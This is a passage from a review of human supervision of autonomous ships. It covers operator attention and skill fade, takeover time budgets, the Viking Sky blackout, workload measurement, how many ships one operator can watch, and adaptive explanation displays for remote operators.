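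What the participants had learned to expect may matter more than the length of the session. Bainbridge claims that operators stop monitoring effectively when the automation has worked acceptably for a long period. The participants had known this ferry for an hour or so at most, and had come to a laboratory for an experiment. By the second event, they had seen the automation reach its limit once. On a real ship, a supervisor might wait months for the first such event.

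The experiment also left out the most obvious signs of lapsed attention, which are failing to monitor the screens and failing to notice an alarm. Cheng and colleagues excluded these from the errors they counted because they required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure that participants could see and hear the takeover request. The experiment therefore tested how well bored people respond when they are already looking, and they responded fairly well if they had a minute. This counts against the idea that a quiet half hour makes a supervisor useless, but it is little evidence about someone who has stopped looking.

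### Skills that fade, and skills nobody learned

A 30-minute session can't test the loss of skill. Veitch and colleagues' 2021 interviews with ferry navigators are more informative. The crew of the *Korsvika* had started to steer by hand at least twice per shift so they wouldn't forget how, and the shipowner had written manual practice into its procedures. One navigator said that after many automatic crossings he needed to steer a couple of times to get the feel of it again. Veitch and colleagues conclude that the decline may set in within days and that regular practice counters it.

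On the *Vikhammer*, nearly every crossing was automatic, and one navigator had not steered manually for a year and a half. The crew took over mainly for ambulance calls, when speed matters more than energy use. They could therefore have to steer manually with little recent practice when mistakes would be serious.

This is good evidence that navigators notice their skills fading, though only five took part and nobody measured how well they steered. It doesn't show how much worse a takeover would be after 18 months.

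Veitch and colleagues also cite the official report on Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty airspeed reading caused the automation to hand control to the crew. The investigators listed the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Because the crew had never been taught this skill, the case fits another of Bainbridge's worries better than it fits skill degradation, which it is often used to illustrate. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have. Shipping will face the same problem once remote operations centres recruit people who have never kept a watch at sea.

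How serious this is depends on what the operator must do in a takeover, which is the third premise. In the canal, sixteen gamers did about as well as sixteen licensed navigators. Both boats were visible, and participants had to move a small, responsive ferry out of the way. Off Land's End, where the fault was hidden, senior navigators noticed it almost at once and cadets did not. Experience seems to matter more for finding a hidden problem than for steering away from an obvious one.

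Designers can reduce how much manual skill operators need. Porathe doubts that fully manual control is possible for remote operators who lost the ability to handle a ship long ago. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag the planned route around a group of fishing boats, and use the joystick only in emergencies. Even with these simpler controls, they would still have to know which way to go.

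### The time a takeover takes

One designer told Veitch and colleagues in a 2019 interview that nobody knew how quickly operators respond, for example to a ten-second warning, and that documenting this would make it much easier to get a shore control centre approved.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues approached the question through a kind of takeover that already happens on ships, when a junior officer on watch calls the master to the bridge. The master has played no part in the events so far and has to arrive, find out what is going on and take control. The researchers treated the ship as if it were autonomous from the master's point of view. They surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls, about 11 each over their careers.

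The next table compares their answers with the shorter times from other work. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports the result for inland vessels, which comes from a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues.

| Situation | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Canal ferry in a simulator, operator at the screens | Not given | 20 or 60 seconds, set by the researchers |
| Highly automated inland vessel, simplified scenario | More than 20 seconds can be expected | Not given |
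| Merchant ship, master's most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes on average | 10.3 minutes on average |
| Merchant ship, master's most stressful call | 3.1 minutes on average | 8.1 minutes on average |

The masters' times include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor at a console would not have to make. But the masters also had an officer to brief them. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters called the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A supervisor ashore may have only alarms and displays, and so could spend the time saved on working out what has happened.

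All of these figures are recollections, and the averages make the time margin look larger than it is. Some masters said they would need up to ten minutes in an emergency, longer than the average of 8.1 minutes available in the most stressful cases. Nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The masters' answers were unrelated to their experience (a correlation of −0.007).

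The masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful kind of call, although they must have dealt with such encounters many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the junior officers had called them too late. A collision-avoidance system that alerts a remote supervisor only after it has run out of options would put the supervisor in the same position.

Whether three minutes is fast enough depends on the encounter. In the crossing example, a supervisor who gets an alarm with 15 minutes left and turns 30° to starboard three minutes later still passes the other ship at 0.9 miles, compared with 1.1 miles for an immediate turn. In the canal, three minutes is far too long, because a boat at 5 knots covers more than 450 metres in that time. Sixty seconds is therefore a short warning for a large ship at sea, and a shipowner can't use the performance that Veitch and colleagues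 measured in a canal to decide how much warning an ocean-going ship should give.

### Viking Sky, 2019

People can also fall out of the decision loop while paying attention. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the four diesel generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The ship, with 1,373 people on board, continued along the Norwegian coast into a severe gale.

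Early that afternoon the alarms returned. Within about 20 minutes the generators had shut down and the ship had lost all propulsion off a lee shore. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting. They restarted the generators after about half an hour. At its closest, the ship was one length from running aground.

Porathe reconstructs the events from the Norwegian investigators' interim report and other public accounts. The oil was low but had not run out, and it was probably sloshing in the heavy sea, so the sensors registered low pressure. The automation then stopped the generators to protect them. Nobody had designed it to check whether the ship was in a good place to stop, and sheltered water was half an hour away.

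Judging by the alarm record, the engineers were still paying attention. Porathe presumes that they did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown, which would be a failure of projection, or level 3 awareness. After an alarm has cleared itself 18 times, people also have reason to expect the next one to clear. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, and recommended that automated systems also report unusual movement in the readings.

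The crew would have needed more than awareness, because they could not postpone the shutdown. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Gunhild Sætren, who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, says human control requires real authority and time as well as situational awareness. Porathe would have given the operators a button to defer the shutdown.

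The *Viking Sky* accident is only a partial guide to autonomous ships. It began in the engine room, and the automation that failed the crew was not navigating. The crew could not miss the loss of power, but a supervisor gets no sign of trouble from a ship that has failed to detect a small boat. Engineers on board the *Viking Sky* could also restart the generators by hand. With nobody aboard, a remote supervisor might have been unable to do anything about the problem, even with a perfect understanding of it.

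### Ways to keep people involved

Some remedies work by changing the job and leave the screen as it is. (Porathe has also sketched a display for getting back into the loop quickly.)

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise manual control for a short period in every shift, and the *Korsvika*'s crew independently started doing the same. The *Vikhammer*'s crew avoided manual crossings because automatic ones use less energy. Steering an uncrewed ship by hand over a data link just for practice would introduce a new risk. Operators can practise in simulators instead, but instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general ways of solving problems, and that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training because they get so little practice.

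**Active tasks.** It is hard to find tasks that keep supervisors engaged. The classic method is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra failures to keep them alert would teach them to distrust the system. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

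A useful task must produce something the supervisor needs and the automation can't supply. Plotting the ship's position from radar ranges every half hour would qualify, since it keeps the supervisor's picture of the surroundings current and checks the satellite position. A supervisor might be able to do this for one ship, but hardly for six.

Porathe proposes scheduling a mix of port approaches, narrow passages and open water in each shift. Supervisors would move between "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time, and a supervisor's current level would determine how much warning the ship had to give. This approach has the advantage of planning for detachment.

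Attention research suggests changing tasks every half hour or so, but if Bainbridge's plant operators are any guide, a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand what is happening. A centre that rotated supervisors every 30 minutes would keep them alert, but they would have only just caught up when they had to move on. The arrangement on the *Korsvika* reduces this problem because the captain and the mate relieve each other on the same ship and route all day, and both are on the bridge for docking.

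If the captain of the *Korsvika* ignores the alert before docking, the ferry automatically stops and holds its position off the quay. Bainbridge argues that the response has to be automatic where a failure develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Stopping suits a ferry near its berth in calm water, but it may be the wrong response for a ship in a busy traffic lane. On the *Viking Sky*, an automatic action meant to protect the engines nearly put the ship on the rocks.

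## Information overload and the number of ships one person can watch

Giving a bored supervisor more ships to watch gives them more to do in quiet periods, but it also means that more ships can need help at the same time. Many plans for remote operations centres rely on one person watching several ships. Their designers need to know how many ships that person can handle when several need help at once, which may be far fewer than they can handle in a quiet period.

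### Workload, overload and underload

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines mental workload as the share of a person's mental capacity that the work demands. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes it from task load, the amount of work there is to do. A crossing encounter puts the same task load on a master and a cadet, but it takes up more of the cadet's capacity. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 articles and found no definition of mental workload that the field as a whole accepts.

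Overload begins when a person has more information or tasks than they can process in the time available. People often confuse overload with its causes, which need different remedies.

| Condition | What it is | Example ashore | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | A state of the person | Two ships need decisions within three minutes, and the supervisor has time for one | Fewer tasks, more time or more people |
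| Display clutter | A property of the screen | Forty labels hide the one ship that matters | Removing or grouping items |
| Alarm flood | A burst of alarms, often from one fault | A power failure sets off every alarm on a ship | Grouping alarms by cause |
| Time pressure | A short deadline | One simple decision, due in 20 seconds | Earlier warning |
| Underload | Too little to do | An empty sea for three hours | A useful task |

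Overload depends on how much a supervisor has to deal with and how much time they have, as well as on how cluttered the screen is. Tidying the screen won't prevent overload if it shows two emergencies, and a supervisor who has half an hour to study a cluttered screen may not be overloaded.

Performance tends to be best at moderate workload and worse at either extreme. A supervisor can go from one extreme to the other almost instantly. Suppose a supervisor is watching six ships cross open water at three in the morning. At 03:02 one reports a crossing encounter with 15 minutes left. The supervisor needs about three minutes to understand it, roughly as long as the masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed. At 03:04 a second ship reports fishing boats across its route. Neither problem is difficult, but the second arrives before the supervisor has understood the first.

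Quiet hours may make overload worse. Longo and colleagues describe a theory of "malleable" attention, in which a person's capacity shrinks when the work demands little. If the theory is right, fewer tasks will overload a supervisor who has had nothing to do since midnight than one who has been moderately busy.

### How researchers measure workload

Researchers can ask people how hard they are working, test how well they perform or record signals from the body. Longo and colleagues found that studies seldom combine all three.

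The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. It costs little, but people normally fill it in afterwards, so a short peak in workload can be averaged out. For example, an hour with 55 idle minutes and five frantic ones could get the same score as an hour of steady work.

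A secondary task measures a supervisor's spare capacity. The supervisor might answer routine radio calls while monitoring, and slower answers would suggest the ships are taking up more attention. But the calls add to the load they are supposed to measure, and a sensible supervisor will ignore them when a ship is in danger.

Eye trackers can monitor a supervisor continuously. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, which is a problem in a darkened control room. Gaze direction shows which screen a supervisor is looking at, but not whether they have understood it.

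Brain recordings can show differences in workload that a questionnaire does not. In *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023) recreated a 2008 collision in the Dover Strait in a bridge simulator. Thirteen mariners kept watch alone, and another thirteen had a lookout who reported nearby ships. The two groups' scores on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, did not differ detectably (p = 0.52). However, an index based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, showed lower workload in the group with a lookout (p = 0.03). That group also reacted 22.5% faster and had fewer collisions.

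The questionnaire may have failed because the two groups contained different people, who can use the same rating scale differently. The EEG index is a ratio of two brain rhythms, so it can rise without showing what the person is struggling with. The researchers also excluded eight of their 34 participants because of poor signals and technical problems, which is a high failure rate for anything a control centre would use every day.

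The result also matters for staffing, because an extra person who only reported other ships made the officer's work easier and safer, while one-to-many supervision leaves fewer people per ship.

### Where the load comes from ashore

The most recent field evidence comes from ferries. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited ships and control centres, mainly in the Nordic countries, and heard from 44 maritime professionals. Both researchers work for the technology company ABB. Some of the professionals' comments concern control centres that do not exist yet, so the study is better evidence of what experienced people expect than of how often things go wrong.

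One control centre had up to 13 screens per workstation, and its systems for navigation, power, alarms and video all worked differently. Supervisors have to combine video, radar and charts in their heads. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, describes the added work of mental rotation, in which an operator turns a remembered view to match the one on the screen. A ship's supervisor has the same problem when a camera faces south and the chart has north at the top, because a boat on the left of the video appears on the right of the chart.

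A supervisor watching several ships also has to remember which facts belong to which ship. Man and Persson's interviewees worried about a "carryover effect", in which someone applies what they know about one ship to another. A supervisor who has just been watching a stand-on ship might assume that the next ship also has to hold its course. The study does not count such mistakes.

Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. Engineers on another described power failures that set off hundreds of alarms at once. False alarms take time to check and can make people less alert to real ones.

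Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that a communication delay of more than about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 12 metres during a two-second delay. The operator has to steer by predicting where the ship is now, which takes attention away from the traffic. Sometimes the link fails, as it did during one of the researchers' visits. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore so that the operator can see what the ship is probably doing during a short outage, though the operator would have to remember that the picture is a simulation.

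In Van de Merwe's study, navigators took longer to understand a plan when the display also showed the reasoning behind it. A few extra seconds hardly matter for one ship, but they add up across several. If each of six ships makes four avoiding manoeuvres an hour and every explanation takes 20 seconds to read, the supervisor spends eight minutes of each hour reading explanations.

### Six ships at ten minutes each

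The best-known staffing plan comes from the MUNIN project, which proposed one operator for six ships. According to Zhang and colleagues, the operator would spend about ten minutes on each ship and so inspect each one every hour. The plan applies to open sea with little traffic. Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, says an operator would have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one if that ship was mooring.

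The number six follows from a measure that robotics researchers call fan-out, which estimates how many vehicles one person can control:

Fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a vehicle can operate before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long the person spends attending to it. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time, so if each vehicle needs a ten-minute inspection once an hour, the fan-out is 60/10, or six.

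In that calculation, six inspections fill the hour, so a three-minute takeover on one ship delays every later inspection, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. The calculation also omits the time needed to switch between ships. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, lists the burden of switching among the open problems when one person manages several vehicles. If an operator needed two minutes to get used to each new ship before a ten-minute inspection, the fan-out would fall to five.

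The schedule also leaves each ship without an inspection for 50 minutes at a time. In the crossing encounter, the two ships approach each other at 17 knots, so a ship 14 miles away when the operator moves on could hit own ship just as the next inspection begins. Cutting inspections to five minutes would free half of each hour for watching the whole fleet, but the operator would learn less about each ship. Either way, the plan depends on alarms to catch any danger that develops between inspections.

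*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes how MUNIN tested the idea. Six nautical officers helped to identify 145 items of information an operator would need. The designers sorted these into nine groups and spread the workstation over six displays. Early trials presented one event on one ship at a time. In May 2015 the researchers added a harder test in which several alerts arrived at once while the operator handled distractions such as radio calls.

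Participants generally coped by deciding which problem to deal with first, though they said they had to concentrate hard. The alerts never involved more than two of the six ships at once. The report lists the result for two simultaneous events as "inconclusive", because of limited data analysis, and says more complex events might still overload an operator. It also says the main hypothesis, that one operator can monitor and control six ships, "cannot be declined", but failing to reject a hypothesis in a small trial is much weaker than showing that it is true.

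Later work has not established how many ships one person can watch. In 2024, Veitch and colleagues found that operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

### When two ships need help at once

An operator who can handle any one problem may still fail when two coincide. If each of n ships needs help for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at a given moment is:

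P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that no ship needs help, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. With six ships and p = 5%, the chance of an overlap is 1 − 0.735 − 0.232, or about 3.3%. With three ships it is 0.7%. Doubling the number of ships makes an overlap more than four times as likely because the number of pairs rises from three to 15.

Over an eight-hour shift, 3.3% comes to about 16 minutes. The risk is higher for a ship that already needs help. When one of six ships needs help, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the other five needs it too. With three ships, the chance is 10%.

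The 5% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The result also depends on whether the ships need help independently of one another. Suppose they share the same weather, which is bad a tenth of the time. Each ship needs help 32% of the time in bad weather and 2% otherwise, so the average is still 5%.

| How often each ship needs help | Two or more of three ships | Two or more of six ships |
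|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time, independently | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 5% of the time, independently | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% on average, with shared weather | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Shared weather doubles the time when two or more of six ships need help at once, and more than triples it for three ships. Nearly all of this overlap occurs during storms, when two or more of the six ships need help 62% of the time. A centre that based its staffing on the yearly average would have too few people during storms.

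Traffic has the same effect if several ships approach one strait together. A lost data link, a false satellite position or a software fault also has this effect if it affects every ship in the fleet. On the *Viking Sky*, according to Porathe, nobody had expected all four generators to stop at once, but they were all exposed to the same heavy sea.

A centre could reduce the shared risk by giving each operator ships in different oceans. The operator would then have to track six sets of weather and traffic conditions, which might make carryover mistakes more likely.

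### What automation and extra systems do to awareness

Automation might protect a busy supervisor's awareness by reducing workload. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested this in a sea simulator in Berlin in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (December 2023). Sixteen students took a 75-metre cargo ship through a Danish fjord, steering by hand on one route and using an autopilot on the other. Half had only simple extra tasks, such as pressing a button to cancel an alarm. The other half had more of these, plus harder ones, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

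The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, the freeze-and-ask test, three times per route. Both the autopilot (p = 0.0008) and the high workload (p = 0.019) reduced awareness. The effects added together, so awareness was lowest when busy participants used the autopilot. The autopilot did not compensate for the extra tasks, although the experiment, with eight people in each workload group, may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

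Projection, the ability to predict events, suffered most, but the two questions that tested it asked for the distance to the next waypoint and the change of course there. A person needs to know both when steering by hand but not when using an autopilot, so participants may have stopped looking them up without becoming less able to predict events. It is more worrying for collision avoidance that participants using the autopilot were worse at reporting how many vessels were close by, even though the chart display showed these in bright red. They were better at describing buildings on the shore, so they seem to have been looking around, but less at what mattered for navigation.

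The participants had no nautical training, and the autopilot followed a route without avoiding other ships. Experienced officers might keep checking the traffic out of habit. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a supervisor can watch more ships simply because each one steers itself.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested the effect of the number of systems more directly. Twelve undergraduates worked with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles to tasks and a system that kept a ship on a set path. They supervised either one or two systems at a time. Supervising two raised their average NASA-TLX score from 40 to 48 and lowered their self-rated awareness from 25 to 17. The total number of tasks was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from having to divide attention. Awareness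 was lower still when the two systems were of different kinds.

The fall in awareness is hard to interpret. The questionnaire, SART, is normally scored by subtracting the demand on a person's attention from the attention they can supply, then adding their understanding. A second system increases demand, so it can lower the score even if understanding stays the same. MUNIN's 2015 test also used SART, as did *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), in which people monitored ground and aerial vehicles. Touch cues improved their overall scores without increasing workload, but that result too would be stronger with a test of what they actually knew.

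In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had 22 undergraduates use displays with and without the systems' reasoning. Including the reasoning lowered workload from about 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%. The extra information reduced workload because it saved participants some work. The vehicle assistant showed the calculations behind its scores, and the ship system helped to diagnose abnormal readings. An explanation can make up for the time it takes to read if it tells supervisors something they would otherwise have to work out, but repeating the obvious only gives them more to read.

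### The case for one supervisor and several ships

Supporters of one-to-many supervision have a strong economic argument. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* reports that replacing a large offshore ship with the smaller, uncrewed Reach Remote 1 cuts the crew requirement by 75%. A cargo ship can't shrink like this because it has to carry freight, so the savings must come from one crew overseeing several ships. One operator of a control centre told Man and Persson that crews account for 50% to 60% of operating costs on short ferry routes. If rules require the crew to stay on board, there is little reason to pay for a control centre as well.

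Another argument, made by Haagensen, is that people have more capacity for work that needs their judgment when technology takes over repetitive tasks. In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, Gilissen (2026) sees the industry already moving from one operator per vessel to one operator overseeing several.

One-to-many supervision also doesn't require anyone to handle two emergencies alone. In the system that SINTEF describes, the crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. An alert brings up full information about the ship in trouble, and if several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them. MUNIN also planned for help, assuming in its slides that for every 30 ships, the five ordinary operators would be joined by a shift leader (which it called a "supervisor"), a relief operator, an engineer and a captain.

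Sharing staff works only if enough of them are free. Suppose that a ship in need of help occupies its operator completely, so the relief operator has to watch that operator's other five ships. If each of the 30 ships independently needs help 5% of the time, at least two of the five operators will be occupied at once about 40% of the time, and one relief operator will not be enough. If each ship needs help only 1% of the time, this will happen 3% of the time. Whether the plan is workable could therefore depend on how often ships need help, which can be learned only from experience at sea. At one control centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator already takes over the rest of the fleet when someone is busy, and participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with more ships.

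The best operational evidence comes from Massterly, which runs a control centre in Norway. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company gained approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, expanded to two per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026. The technician on the first three-vessel shift said dialogue with the crews made it work.

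Those crews still navigated from the bridge. The chief engineer's job moved ashore, and Kongsberg Maritime describes that job as monitoring and controlling power, ballast water and deck machinery. The trial supports remote engineering for three ships. SINTEF says the next goal is approval to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain.

In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* reported no known published demonstration of one person robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The closest candidate since then is an exercise in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, which SINTEF says showed that managing several vessels as one fleet is feasible. SINTEF does not report response times, missed hazards, workload or how the crew coped when two ships needed help at the same time.

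## Adaptive displays: showing less, more or something else at the right time

An adaptive display changes what it shows, or when, according to the situation, the operator's state or a request. SINTEF's fleet system is a simple example, as it expands its view of a ship after an alert. More ambitious designs would also estimate how busy or inattentive the supervisor is and choose an explanation to suit.

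### What makes the display change

Each trigger for a change works only under certain conditions.

| Trigger | Example in the crossing encounter | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's request | The supervisor clicks on "Why not slow down?" | The supervisor suspects there is something worth asking |
| The traffic situation | The predicted CPA falls below a mile, so the display adds the planned turn and the rule | The software has detected the other ship |
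| An estimate of the supervisor's state | The supervisor hasn't looked at the radar for two minutes, so the other ship's symbol starts to blink | The estimate is right and points to a remedy |

Some researchers call a display "adaptable" if the user changes it and "adaptive" if the system does. The difference matters for responsibility, because a supervisor who never opened the sensor view made a choice, while one whose display closed it may not know that it was available.

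By comparison, each level of the layered display that van de Merwe and colleagues tested showed the same kinds of information, no matter who was watching or how busy they were.

Adaptive automation goes further than an adaptive display because it reallocates tasks. For example, a collision-avoidance system that normally waits for approval before turning the ship might stop waiting when the supervisor seems overloaded. If the estimate of overload is wrong, the ship makes a turn that nobody approved. An adaptive display with the same wrong estimate only shows the supervisor the wrong information, but this can end just as badly if the system will turn in a minute unless someone objects.

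### The argument for selecting information

The case for adaptive displays is short:

1. Supervisors need different information at different moments.
2. Showing all of it all the time costs them time.
3. The display should therefore select what they need.

The first two claims have some support. Officers who tried contrastive explanations found them less useful in simple encounters, and van de Merwe's navigators took longer to understand a plan when the display included the reasoning. But the conclusion also requires that the system can tell what the supervisor needs, which is much harder to show.

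A supervisor who leaves a proposal to turn 30° to starboard unanswered for three minutes may be overloaded and need less on the screen, may have stopped paying attention and need an alarm, or may be comparing the turn with the radar picture and need to be left alone. The system records the same silence in each case. Even a perfect measurement of workload would not be enough to decide what to display, because it would show that the supervisor was struggling but not which fact was missing.

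The best moment to show something is also uncertain. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes varying transparency as the user's mental state changes. It cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people rely less on an AI's first suggestion, and can be more accurate, if they see it after making their own assessment. A ship's display could mark the other vessel, prompt the supervisor to decide which ship gives way, and show the planned turn 30 seconds later. If the ship is waiting for approval, the delay reduces clearance in the crossing encounter by about 70 metres. That loss might be acceptable if it keeps the supervisor forming an independent view, but it would not be in a narrow channel.

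In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (April 2025), Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues analysed 14 empirical articles and found that design recommendations had shifted from high, static transparency towards transparency that adapts. This shift in advice does not establish that supervisors perform better with adaptive designs.

### A closed loop for explanations

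The most complete maritime proposal comes from Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies published up to March 2025 and then outlined a framework of their own. It has five parts:

- **Inputs** describe the ship, its surroundings and the operator. They include sensor confidence, the CPA and TCPA, the COLREGs rule in use, traffic, visibility and the quality of the data link. For the operator, they include response times, signs of workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and situation awareness.
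- **A state estimator** combines the evidence about the operator.
- **An explanation manager** chooses between an overview, the reasons for a plan, its uncertainty, alternative actions and an explanation for an emergency takeover.
- **Outputs** appear mainly on the chart display, and some go to other ships.
- **A record** keeps what the system showed, as evidence for testing and regulation.

The operator's response then becomes a new input, which closes the loop.

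The next table applies the framework to the crossing encounter under an approval arrangement. The framework sets no thresholds for moving from one explanation to another, so the table shows only one possible sequence.

| Minutes to closest approach | Evidence entering the loop | Explanation chosen | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Quiet sea, good data link | Overview | Course north, 12 knots, no action planned |
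| 15 | Predicted CPA of zero, crossing rule applies | Reasons | The 30° starboard turn passes the other ship at 1.1 miles, the present course at 0 |
| 12 | No reply, and radar and AIS disagree about the other ship's position | Uncertainty | Both positions and the range of possible passing distances |
| 9 | No reply, and the supervisor is busy with a second ship | Alternatives | Turning 30° now gives 0.7 miles, turning 60° gives 1.3 |
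| 6 | Still no reply | Emergency takeover | Turning 60° now gives 0.8 miles, with buttons to order the turn or steer manually |

The design is appealing because the supervisor never has to read all five explanations at once. But at nine minutes, the growing danger is a reason to show more even though the supervisor's workload is a reason to show less. Zhang and colleagues want the display to respond to both, but give no rule for when they conflict. Such conflicts will be common in a centre where one person watches six ships, because a second ship in trouble raises both the risk and the workload.

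Some of the inputs would also be hard to obtain during a watch. A supervisor with nine minutes left to avoid a collision can't stop to complete a trust questionnaire or a SAGAT test. A working system would have to infer trust and situation awareness from behaviour such as response times, and would again face the problem that a supervisor's silence is ambiguous.

After an accident, investigators know roughly what a fixed display showed, but with an adaptive display they would need a log of every change to tell whether the supervisor overlooked a warning or never received it. Zhang and colleagues recommend audit trails that link each explanation to the operator's response and the outcome. These trails would also provide the data needed to find out whether the explanation manager chooses well.

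### Porathe's display for getting back into the loop

Porathe addresses the narrower problem of an operator who is summoned by an alarm and has no idea what is happening on the ship. In 2021 he proposed a "quickly getting into the loop display". His *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022) sketches a screen that opens with the alarm and always puts the same kind of information in the same place, so operators can learn where to look.

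An icon at the top left identifies the problem. For a possible collision, it shows the type and size of the other ship and the angle from which someone on the bridge would see it. Beside it, a countdown shows the time until the automation acts. A weather symbol shows wind, current and visibility. Visibility matters because a different COLREGs rule applies when it is restricted. The text below describes the problem, cites the rule or checklist, and states what the system is preparing to do. The screen also shows a chart or camera view, and its border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

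In the 2022 example, another ship approaches from port and should give way but has not. Rule 17 allows own ship to manoeuvre, and the system will do so in 36 seconds. The operator can also order the manoeuvre immediately.

Thirty-six seconds is short compared with the roughly three minutes that the master mariners surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed in an emergency. Porathe had also written in 2021 that the display should support decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and that the automation should take full responsibility for split-second ones. A supervisor who first saw the screen with 36 seconds left could probably follow what the ship was about to do, but would have little chance of finding a mistake in the plan. The system acts when the countdown reaches zero, so a late supervisor does no harm if the plan is sound.

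The 2021 paper gives an example similar to the crossing encounter. A solid green line marks the system's choice, a turn to starboard behind the other ship, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show ones that don't. The operator can override the system by clicking another line. Porathe describes the score only as "some kind of certainty index", so a supervisor might misread it as a 98% chance of passing safely.

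By 2023, Porathe had added possible manoeuvres for the other ship. If its officer announces a turn by radio, the supervisor can click on that route, and the automation then bases its decision on it. This improves on a display that only explains, because the supervisor can correct the system's assumption without taking over the steering.

The display remains a concept. Porathe did the 2021 work at his desk because of pandemic restrictions, called the 2022 version a work in progress and left testing to future studies. The 2023 paper develops the idea without reporting a trial. Operators might read the screen as quickly as he intends, but nobody has yet published a measurement of how much time it saves.

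### Advice from other safety-critical work

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, collected design advice from 12 articles about human oversight. Their database came from a search in November 2022, and covers cars, military systems and offshore installations as well as ships. They recommend the following, among other things:

- Make the automation's workings visible to the operator.
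- Let partly autonomous systems adapt to the environment and to the state of the person.
- Use touch to direct attention when time is short.
- Standardise alerts across manufacturers.
- Avoid excessive false alarms.
- Give oversight tasks to people with the right experience.

The recommendation to adapt to the operator comes from a 2015 conference paper by Barnes and colleagues on people working with several autonomous systems, and it predates most of the technology it would now apply to. The advice on standard alerts comes from a 2020 driving study. It is hard to combine with adaptation, because a display that changes with its user is harder to standardise. Porathe's design suggests a compromise, in which the layout and symbols stay the same while the timing and content change.

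Saghafian and colleagues also cite research on automated cars that found people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. An adaptive display might shorten that recovery, but it can't help if too little time remains for any action.

### Tests of adaptation

No published experiment appears to have compared adaptive and fixed displays for navigators supervising an autonomous ship. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction* (2025), a review of human factors in remote ship operation, finds that research and practical application both lag behind the technology. The closest maritime result in Zhang and colleagues' review is a voice system that gave beginners prompts about the situation and improved their awareness in a simulator. This is very different from a screen that selects what to show an experienced supervisor.

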